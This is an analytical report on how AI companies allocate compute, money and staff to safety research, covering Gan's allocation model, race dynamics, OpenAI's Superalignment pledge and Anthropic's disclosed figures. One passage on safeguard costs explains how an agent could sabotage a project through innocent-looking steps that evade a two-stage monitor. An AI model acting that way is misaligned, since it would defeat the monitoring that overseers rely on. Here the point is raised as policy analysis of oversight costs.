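Gan's main comparisons use a safety share of 14.8%, which is the most that can be reached by taking compute from customers if they may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of customers' compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% lowers it by 1 − √(35.2/45), or 11.5%. A regulator willing to take more from customers would choose a larger safety share, so the model doesn't show that 14.8% is right. The first ten percentage points added to the safety share lower the probability of catastrophe by 17 points, and the last 15 lower it by 10.

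### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% in the first row is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he describes his results as what that example's judgments imply. He also ran the model with lower figures. The last column uses a safety share that changes over time, at the same cost to customers as a constant 14.8%:

| Assumed probability at full speed | Constant 14.8% share | Share that starts high and falls |
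|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

In every row, the changing share removes about half of the accumulated hazard, so someone who finds 75% absurd can still use the model to compare policies.

The productivity of safety research, σ, affects that comparison more, and its value is also based on a judgment. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This assumes that safety research works well. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is the same, the probability of catastrophe is 98% at full speed and 97% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. If it is one and a half times as productive, the same share cuts the probability from 51% to 31%.

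Gan's paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and says he checked all of it. His numerical checks are extensive, but he acknowledges that they test whether he solved the model correctly, not whether the danger and productivity he assumed are accurate.

### Why safety should come early

Given the same allowance for lost services, the best policy Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the share in steps until it is back at 5% when capability is halfway to its endpoint. The probability of catastrophe is then 51%, compared with 58% for the constant share. A much simpler policy, which gives safety 25.8% of compute for the first three tenths of the capability gain and 5% afterwards, results in a probability of 52%.

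Knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces all the danger still to come, while knowledge gained on the last day protects against almost nothing. Customers also lose less when they give up compute early. The company's stock of chips grows eightfold over the 18 months, and better models mean that each unit of customer compute provides ten times as much service by the end. Giving up one per cent of compute therefore deprives customers of far more service in the last month than in the first.

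In the growth models, safety's share rises over time if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. Gan attributes the difference to three of his assumptions: how he values lost services, when the danger ends, and how safety learning depends on compute.

Gan's regulator gives a unit of customer services the same weight at every date, but in the growth models people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so sacrifices for safety become easier to bear later. If AI made people rich within the takeoff period, this would be a reason to delay those sacrifices. Over 18 months, though, most people's incomes may not change much, even if AI models do.

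Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because the final system is under control and can help align its successors. New knowledge therefore loses value as the end of the period approaches, because less danger remains. If the danger continued afterwards, knowledge would keep more of its value. Under Gan's other assumptions, safety compute would still decline relative to customer compute, but more slowly.

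Finally, learning in the model depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. A 5% share produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last, even though 5% is eight times as many chips by then. This assumption may be reasonable if more capable models take proportionally more compute to study. It is harder to defend for experiments that need a lot of chips, since a company can't run them until it has enough. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the total stock, growth in compute would no longer favour early safety work.

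Two arguments from the previous section also favour doing safety work later. The first is that AI agents could make safety research more productive as they improve. In Gan's model, productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period before safety's share should grow relative to the share for customers. The second is that old fixes may stop working on more capable systems. If knowledge from the start of the period loses half its protective effect by the end, Gan's model puts the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 87%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces it only to 77%. If both happen, the best policy could shift towards later safety work.

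The conflict with the growth models matters less for decisions made before takeoff begins. Under Gan's best policy, more than a third of compute goes to safety on the day AI fully automates coding. A company now at 5% would have to increase its share about sevenfold by then, and could reduce it only later.

### Who should give up the compute

In the table of constant shares, all the extra safety compute came from customers. The company could instead take it from capability research, which slows progress. At the 14.8% allocation, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, about three days. That gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, so a point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers.

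But delay also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once takeoff is over. How much the wait for compute matters depends on whether customers can use the freed chips. If they can use all of them, the customer share of compute jumps from 35% to 95% when takeoff ends, so each month of delay does a lot of harm, and taking compute from customers now does less. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customer share only returns to 45%, so delay does little harm and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after takeoff.

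That figure applies when the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services. If the regulator allows a loss of more than about 30%, taking additional safety compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even when customers can use every freed chip. By then, customers have so little compute left that losing more hurts them badly.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, since taking a percentage point from a larger share delays progress less. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. He concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. The corresponding figure for 2025 was 62%, just below the threshold, so the recommendation would have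 been the opposite a year earlier if customers could use all the freed chips. These percentages also include free users and some safety work. The reasoning that a company already rationing its customers has less compute to take from them is sound, but the exact threshold should not be treated as a guide for policy.

Slowing capability research isn't always safer. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only leave people exposed to each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research reduces the hazard more than taking it from customers only if safety research is at least 16% as productive as he assumes.

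### When safety work also advances capability

Gan tests capability spillover by letting each unit of safety compute also do a fifth of a unit of capability research. If safety gets 14.5% of compute and capability research keeps 50%, the safety work adds the equivalent of 2.9 percentage points to capability research, compared with 1 point at the original 5% share. Capability advances about 2% faster, and the probability of catastrophe is 58.7% instead of 58.1%.

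That is a small increase in danger, but spillover has a larger effect on how much compute the regulator can move to safety. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for part of what they gave up, so the regulator can move more compute before reaching the limit on lost services. Spillover is therefore a reason for a larger safety share in Gan's model, and a regulator who knew about it could get the probability down to about 53%.

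Not knowing whether safety research also improves capability (spillover) matters more than not knowing how well that research works. Gan compares 13 versions of the technology and looks for the constant shares that would do least badly whichever version is true. In the ten versions without spillover, choosing in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best choice with full knowledge. With spillover, the increase can reach 5.9 points at the 11.5% limit when customers can use all the freed chips. Finding out which safety research also improves capability would therefore be valuable, but the AI Futures Project expects that a regulator would find this hard.

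### Why competing developers choose less safety

The company in Gan's model has no goals of its own and does what the regulator decides. Real companies compete, and each may choose less safety than all of them would prefer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in 2016 with a simple model of an AI race. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each developer can rationally cut its own safety investment to win, even though the resulting risk of a calamity in which nobody wins is high.

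An invented example shows how this happens. Two companies, A and B, race for a prize worth 100, and each chooses whether to be careful or careless. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, and a careless one 40% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a careless company beats a careful one 80% of the time. The table gives A's expected payoff, first if a catastrophe only destroys the prize, and then if it also costs each company 80:

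| | Catastrophe destroys the prize | Catastrophe also costs each company 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 45 | 37 |
| A careless, B careful | 48 | 20.8 |
| A careful, B careless | 18 | −9.2 |
| Both careless | 30 | −2 |

When a catastrophe destroys only the prize, A does better by being careless whatever B does. A gets 48 instead of 45 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 18 if B is careless. The same is true for B, so both are careless and get 30, although each would get 45 if both were careful. Promising to be careful wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

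When each company would also lose 80 in a catastrophe, A prefers to be careful if it expects B to be careful. If it expects B to be careless, it still prefers to be careless, and both then expect to lose 2. Leaving the race would be worse for A. Even if B became careful once it was alone, it would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, so A would expect to lose 8. To be careful, companies in this position need good evidence that their rival is being careful too, but they don't need a penalty.

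Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a similar choice, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also moves resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that merging firms, regulating their resources or helping them make binding commitments can sometimes improve matters.

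Economic models differ on whether more competitors always increase the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make everyone less reckless, probably because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to gain from taking risks. Players in that model race by increasing a dangerous activity that kills everyone past an unknown threshold, whereas firms in the 2026 model divide up a fixed pool of resources. Merging AI companies might therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on which model is closer to the real industry. Both models imply that a single developer would be safer than two.

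A developer that chooses a high safety share alone may also achieve little if a rival keeps racing. Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a leading country that pauses for 12 months to do safety work while a follower continues at full speed. If the follower's danger ends once the leader completes its takeoff period, the pause cuts the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower also completes its takeoff period, the pause cuts the probability only from 99% to 94%. These levels again depend on assumed inputs, but the follower's own safety work makes a large difference. Under another policy for the leader, the probability is 90% if the follower does only its usual safety work and 51% if it matches the leader's.

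## How much compute and money safety work receives

Gan assumes that his imaginary company starts with 5% of its compute in safety, but firm evidence about real companies is scarce. OpenAI made a large promise in 2023 that it apparently didn't keep. Anthropic has published an estimate for one week in July 2026. For most other developers, outsiders have to rely on company accounts and rough estimates of how many chips each one has. These show what a company could devote to safety, which may be very different from what it does devote.

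### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Gan points out that the commitment predates the current proposals to regulate how companies divide their compute.

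It is easy to misremember this as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute. The words "secured to date" tied it to what the company had in mid-2023, and the company has grown enormously since. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research institute estimates OpenAI's stock at the end of each year, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured exactly the 100,000 units it had in December. A fifth of that is 20,000 units, and this is what happens to their share:

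| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | 20,000 units as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 100,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | about 400,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | about 1.7 million | 1.2% |

So OpenAI could have fully kept its promise and still ended 2025 with about 1% of its compute in Superalignment. The amount may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It may also have been smaller, because "over the next four years" could mean either that the team would have 20,000 units throughout or that it would get one year's use of them spread over the four years. On the second reading, the team would have had 5,000 units at a time, or 0.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

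The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also thought safety had come to matter less at OpenAI than new products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

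Former staff may have had grievances, but Leike publicly confirmed that compute was short. He gave no figure. The end of the team doesn't prove that OpenAI's total safety compute fell, because the people who stayed could have continued similar work elsewhere in the company. The four years don't end until July 2027, but outsiders can't check the promise because it has no agreed way of counting compute, no yearly targets and no published accounts. Even the team it was meant for seems to have had trouble holding the company to it.

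### Anthropic's 6%

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and that about 12% went to AI-driven research and development. Ghaffary's range of 6% to 12% for safety monitoring seems to combine the two figures. EconoTimes is probably right to separate them, since Gan also attaches only the 6% to safety. Anyone quoting 12% as the upper end of Anthropic's safety share would first need to check what it counts.

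The 6% figure depends on which week is measured as well as on the counting rule. Suppose research normally uses 100 units of compute a day, 6 of them for safety, and a big training run adds 50 units a day for a week. The safety share for that week falls to 4%, although safety researchers have as much compute as before. A week without any big run would make the share look higher than usual. Repeated measurements would solve this, and Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators, working inside the company, track such figures. It also expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together.

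Turning 6% of research compute into a share of all compute requires knowing how much compute goes to research. The best source is the accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Gan's minimum of 73% for everything other than paying customers comes from these accounts, and it covers research, free users and the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between these uses, so it has no separate stock of research chips to count.

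By Anthropic's own count, safety gets 6% of its research compute, which is 3% of all its compute if research takes 50% of the total and 4.4% if research takes 73%. The 3% figure is closer to the truth if free users and internal use account for much of the 73%. Safety's share couldn't exceed 6% even if research used all of Anthropic's compute. Gan's assumption of 5% is therefore somewhat high if it covers only safety research, but not if it also covers safeguards on models in use.

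According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. If the July week's safety share was typical, about $270 million to $390 million of the 2026 spending went to safety research. Because total spending almost quadrupled, safety spending would have nearly doubled even if its share had halved. A measurement from only one date can't show whether the share rose or fell.

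Spending also overstates how fast compute grew. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters together. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. If safety teams were charged their share of those prices, their budget grew faster than their compute.

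### What other companies' accounts show

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. None of the breakdowns has a line for safety. The last row of this table is therefore hypothetical, and applies Anthropic's 6% to all three:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
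|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for running models | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Research as a share of compute spending | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Safety compute at 6% of research | $246 million | $8.5 million | $11 million |

The figures for Anthropic are the least certain because Epoch AI took them from press reports written before the company had published any accounts. The 60% figure for Anthropic is still close to Gan's minimum of 62% for the same year, which covers everything except paying customers.

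With the same safety share, Anthropic would spend more than ten times as much per year on safety compute as either Chinese company. Some safety research is only possible with a large budget. To test whether a training method still works on a frontier model, a team has to train one, or at least a good part of one, and $11 million would cover little of that. A small company could have a much higher safety share than Anthropic and still be unable to afford that experiment. A lot of useful work is cheap, though. Chen and colleagues had agents work on alignment failures by training a small model for half an hour at a time.

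OpenAI's accounts are less complete. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion. Those numbers come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The headline figures don't separate safety spending from other costs.

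Safety's share of a company's compute could easily fall without anyone deciding to cut it. Gan cites Epoch AI's estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received 6% of research compute in both years, its share of all compute would have dropped from 4.5% to 3% because OpenAI was serving more customers.

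For Google and Meta, it is unclear what total safety compute should be measured against, because both companies also use their chips for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that Google had around 4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind and the running of its models take slightly under half of Google's total. If DeepMind used 50,000 H100 equivalents for safety, that would be 1.25% of Google's compute but more than 2.5% of DeepMind's. Meta's total is similarly hard to interpret because it uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see. The total is simpler for xAI, which has perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, most of them in two data centres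 in Memphis.

Epoch AI's estimates for these companies cover total compute and don't separate out safety. Anthropic's 6% isn't a reliable estimate of what they spend on safety. They may spend a smaller share, since Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes safety most seriously, but that is a guess based on reputation.

### The cost of safeguards on models in use

The 6% covers research. A company also pays to protect the models customers already use, mostly by running other programs that check what goes in and out. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers (models trained to recognise a particular kind of content) that block help with biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that for some models these classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model, and that this cuts into the company's profit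 margins.

These classifiers stop people from misusing a model that is doing what it was asked, so they aren't safety work in the sense used here, but monitoring agents for sabotage is, and it costs compute in much the same way. If Anthropic spent 5% of its customer compute on safeguards of all kinds, the total would look like this:

| Research share of all compute | Safety research | Safeguards on the rest | Total |
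|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 73% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 5.7% |

The table counts all compute outside research as customer compute. This is an oversimplification, but changing the split would barely affect the totals. Including safeguards could nearly double the reported share at a company with a large customer business, but would add much less at one that uses most of its compute for research.

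Checking a single conversation takes far less compute than it used to. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported an overhead of about 1%. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first stage screens every conversation with a test that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already done. Only suspicious conversations go to the second stage, a classifier that needs more compute.

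Suppose a full check costs 20% as much as the conversation it checks, so checking every conversation adds 20% to the total cost. If a cheap test that costs 0.5% screens every conversation first and sends one in twenty to the full check, the added cost is 0.5% plus a twentieth of 20%, or 1.5%. Amodei's 5% and the 1% don't necessarily conflict, since companies don't run the same safeguards on every model and it takes time to replace old ones.

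The total cost of safeguards may not be falling, though, because developers have more to check now that agents work for hours. Two-stage checking may also work less well for agents. A request for help with a weapon usually looks suspicious in itself, but an agent could sabotage a project through a series of steps that each look innocent, so that the cheap first test never flags them for the second. A monitor able to follow and understand the whole series might cost a sizeable fraction of what the agent costs to run. Guarding against familiar kinds of misuse will most likely keep getting cheaper while control gets more expensive, but OpenAI's description of the cost of monitoring GPT-6 Astra as "significant" and Amodei's single figure are not enough to establish a trend.

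Measures of compute leave out the sales that companies lose when they delay or restrict a model for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models, so that safety measures could keep pace. A company that held back a model for two months without hiring anyone or running extra experiments would show no change in its safety share, although it might have given up more money than its safety team costs in a year.

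### Philanthropy and government money

A good deal of safety research happens at universities and non-profits, and much of it relies on donations. One writer at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety comes to between $250 million and $600 million a year. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's safety research would use about $540 million to $780 million of compute a year, not counting salaries. That is probably about as much as all Western philanthropy for AI safety, or more.

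Governments that publish budgets for this work spend even less. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies in the field, had about £66 million a year in 2025. That July it launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million in grants for alignment and control research. The project's backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian government, so adding up separate totals for companies, charities and governments would count some money twice.

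Comparing dollars understates the value of outside funding in one respect, because donations can pay for work that no company wants done, such as checking a company's claims about its own model. ChinaTalk points out that in the West a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any leading AI company considers important. On the estimate above, an extra million dollars would increase a company's safety compute by about 0.2%, while the same amount might fund a small independent group for a year. But outsiders often can't get access to the most capable models or can't afford the compute to study them.

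ChinaTalk expects outside funding to grow well beyond $1 billion next year, as people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI become able to sell them. Sacra reports that Anthropic recorded about $2 billion of charges in the third quarter of 2026 for matching donations, which may be an early sign of this growth, although charities unrelated to AI may receive most of the money. Outside funding would be less independent than it looks if the main donors to safety research have most of their wealth in the AI companies that researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Those donors could still be sincere, but a group that wants to argue for shutting down a profitable product might prefer other funding.

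Independent safety research in China has almost no dedicated funding. ChinaTalk argues that the cause is mainly practical, and that plenty of people there would like to do the work. The country has 539 billionaires, any of whom could fund a research field, but charitable giving totaled only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies provide 77% of Chinese giving. Most of it goes to causes the government already approves of, with health and education together receiving 62%.

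Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, in a system overseen by the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that within a few years of the law, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% from Chinese sources. ChinaTalk doubts that the government would allow large foreign donations for AI safety even if it were fully convinced of the danger.

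State-backed institutions do most of the work instead, and safety has to compete with their other goals. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Lab, for example, both train their own models. China's counterpart to the UK institute, which began in February 2025, is a network of people already employed by other organisations and has no budget or staff of its own. State institutes and companies may spend a lot on safety without publishing it, so this doesn't show that China as a whole spends little. But Chinese researchers have far fewer places to take an unfashionable idea or a concern that a state-backed laboratory is being careless.

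### Why capital spending is the wrong comparison

The ratio of the industry's spending on chips and data centres to safety grants means very little, though it is a popular way to show how small safety funding is. Epoch AI expects this capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Dividing that by ChinaTalk's estimate of philanthropic safety funding gives between $1,700 and $4,000 of capital spending for every dollar of grants. Both inputs are reasonable estimates.

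Comparing capital spending on data centres with grants for safety research makes safety's share look smaller than it is. Most of the data centres aren't for the systems people are worried about. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else. Capital spending in one year also pays for equipment that will work for several, while a grant is usually spent within a year or two. And the comparison leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety, which is probably most of the total.

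Suppose $1,000 of capital spending buys compute that is divided up in the same proportions as today's stock. Less than $500 would go to the five leading developers. If they used half of their compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, research would get at most $250. If they all gave 6% of research compute to safety, safety would get up to $15. Under the headline ratio, which counts only grants, the figure would be between 25 and 60 cents.

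The $15 figure is too high if other companies devote a smaller share of their research compute to safety than Anthropic does. At 1%, safety would get up to $2.50, which is still at least four times what the headline ratio suggests. A fairer comparison uses the same resource at the same company over the same period. In Anthropic's July week, about $16 of research compute went to other work for every $1 that went to safety. That gap is far smaller than 4,000 to 1, but it is still large for a company that tells its investors its technology could threaten humanity.

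## How many people work on safety and how much research they publish

AI companies rarely publish how many people they employ to work on safety, so outsiders have to estimate the number from job titles and web pages, or count research papers instead.

### Safety staff at four companies

In March 2026 Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, asked the leading AI companies how many people they employ on safety. They declined to give her figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business information from the web. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies have an estimated 11,000 employees or more, so safety staff make up about 3.4% of the total.

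Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people whose work relates to safety. Its broad definition of safety included aligning models with human values, security, and keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Glass.ai also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in schemes that pay for reports of flaws. A count of only alignment and control staff would leave out many of these people. But Glass.ai will have missed alignment researchers who don't describe their work online.

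OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimate was too low, but again declined to provide a better one. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", so the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people there reduce AI risk as their day job. xAI didn't reply.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do as much safety work as 100 full-time staff, and a search for safety staff might find none of them. But a company could use this argument to defend almost any number, and it can't expect outsiders to use any better figures it keeps private.

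Suppose the companies are right and the true number is two or three times higher:

| Safety staff | Share of all 11,000 employees | Share of researchers, if half of employees are researchers | Share of researchers, if a fifth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 (Glass.ai's count) | 3.4% | 6.8% | 17% |
| 746 (twice as many) | 6.8% | 13.6% | 34% |
| 1,119 (three times as many) | 10.2% | 20.3% | 51% |

Even if Glass.ai found only a third of the safety staff, safety staff would be just a tenth of all employees. Safety's share of researchers is much less certain because the companies don't publish how many of their employees do research. The last column uses the proportion from the invented laboratory, and its bottom figure is hard to believe because it would mean more researchers work on safety than on everything else. The last two columns also treat everyone in Glass.ai's count as a researcher, which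 overstates safety's share.

Olson suggests that safety may not be the priority the companies claim, partly because she had to rely on web searches to count their safety staff. The companies' silence about staff numbers is only weak evidence of that, because a company that counts strictly might not want journalists to compare it with a rival that counts generously.

One of Olson's own examples also shows that headcount can be a poor measure of what a team achieves. A core team of roughly a dozen people, about 0.3% of a workforce of 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that earned Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize. A small safety team with a good idea and plenty of compute could likewise achieve more than a large one with neither.

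### The field outside the companies

Many safety researchers work at universities, non-profits and government institutes. In September 2025, one researcher estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents. About 600 of them did technical work, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or testing models for dangerous behaviour. The other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same researcher had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents.

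The researcher found organisations through web searches, with help from an AI research tool, and listed about 70 that do technical safety work. For each one, the researcher looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made an informed guess at how many people worked on safety.

The field count's guesses for companies were low, at 40 people for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Six months later, Glass.ai found about three times as many at Anthropic. Anthropic was growing fast, but most of the gap is probably because the field count covered only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, which left out much of the security and user-protection work that Glass.ai included.

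The field count also left out people who do safety research at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, which is common in universities. An academic who spends half her time on new alignment methods and half on ordinary AI research wouldn't be counted. It also missed several Chinese groups, and its figures were too low for some of the organisations it did include. It listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where someone who works there estimated 18.

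The list also included some policy institutes that mostly study other things, which inflated the count, but the omissions were probably larger. Each time the researcher updated the list, the estimates for earlier years went up, and one reader calculated from those revisions that the latest count might be 50% to 100% too low. If so, there were between 900 and 1,200 technical safety researchers in 2025.

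The rise from 300 to 600 people is 26% a year, but part of it comes from organisations the first list missed. The trend fitted to the newer list is 21% a year, which implies about 340 people in 2022 instead of 300.

The true growth rate could still be higher than 21%, because the researcher estimated earlier years by assuming that every organisation had always been its present size. The chart therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Overcounting the early years makes later growth look slower than it was.

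The companies' workforces have grown faster. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 roughly four years later, an average increase of nearly 80% a year. This growth is a poor measure of growth in capability research, because many of the new employees build, sell or support products. One rough estimate is that the number of capability researchers has grown by 30% to 40% a year.

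If the number of capability researchers grew by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would fall by 28% in three years. With growth rates of 30% and 26%, it would fall by only 9%. Safety research therefore probably grew more slowly than capability research between 2022 and 2025, but the estimates are too rough to rule out that it grew as fast.

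### When companies close or reorganise teams

Counting safety staff by team can mislead because companies often rename, merge and close teams. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. The team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Despite the team's name, promoting that mission isn't alignment research in the sense used here. Even if all seven members had been alignment researchers, losing them would have lowered Glass.ai's count for the four companies by less than 2%.

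OpenAI had closed similar teams before Mission Alignment, including Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. A company that keeps closing teams concerned with long-term risk may find it harder to recruit for the next one, even if it reassigns everyone. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

Whether OpenAI closed another team that summer is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and moved senior members into existing teams. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement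 all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's updated report, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), also treats the matter as disputed.

Both accounts could be largely accurate if OpenAI still employs people to do this work but no longer groups them in one central unit. Counting safety staff by team name would then show a large fall, while counting them by what they do might show none. Neither method measures whether the work has become less effective. A biologist who joins a larger biology team may do better research there, but she may also find it harder to delay a launch when her manager is responsible for releasing the product.

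### Safety's share of published research

A study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, part of CSET, found that about 2% of all AI research papers were about safety, Semafor reported in April 2024. The share was 5% for American papers published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for Chinese ones.

The researchers searched the records of 260 million scholarly articles for papers that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety. They counted papers on topics such as bias, so the share for alignment and control alone would have been lower. The study also predates most of today's AI industry. OpenAI, for instance, was not among the major contributors it identified.

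The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but safety's share of AI papers may not have risen. If the number of all AI papers had doubled every two years, it would have grown 5.7-fold over the same period, and a fourfold increase in safety papers would have meant a smaller share.

The more recent *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)* looks at individual companies, covering 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. One of Google's Gemini models estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Work counted as safety research only if its probability for safety rounded up to one. A curve fitted to each company's results shows how its safety share changed over time.

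Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. The author, who wants a very high share of companies' research to be on safety, found the drop at Anthropic the most surprising result. The author explains that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about its products, such as its coding tool Claude Code.

Another explanation is that the study missed a large part of Anthropic's safety research. The company publishes many safety results only on a separate alignment blog, which the study didn't cover. Suppose Anthropic's main research page had 30 posts in a year and 12 were about safety, a share of 40%. If another 15 safety posts appeared only on the alignment blog, the true share would be 60%. A growing alignment blog could therefore make Anthropic's safety share appear to fall while it was rising.

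The author acknowledges other problems with the comparison. Google DeepMind's list includes ordinary papers, while the other two companies choose which results deserve a blog post, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic. Google DeepMind's list also includes a lot of research on science and other applications, which lowers its safety share. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so the study is poor evidence for ranking them.

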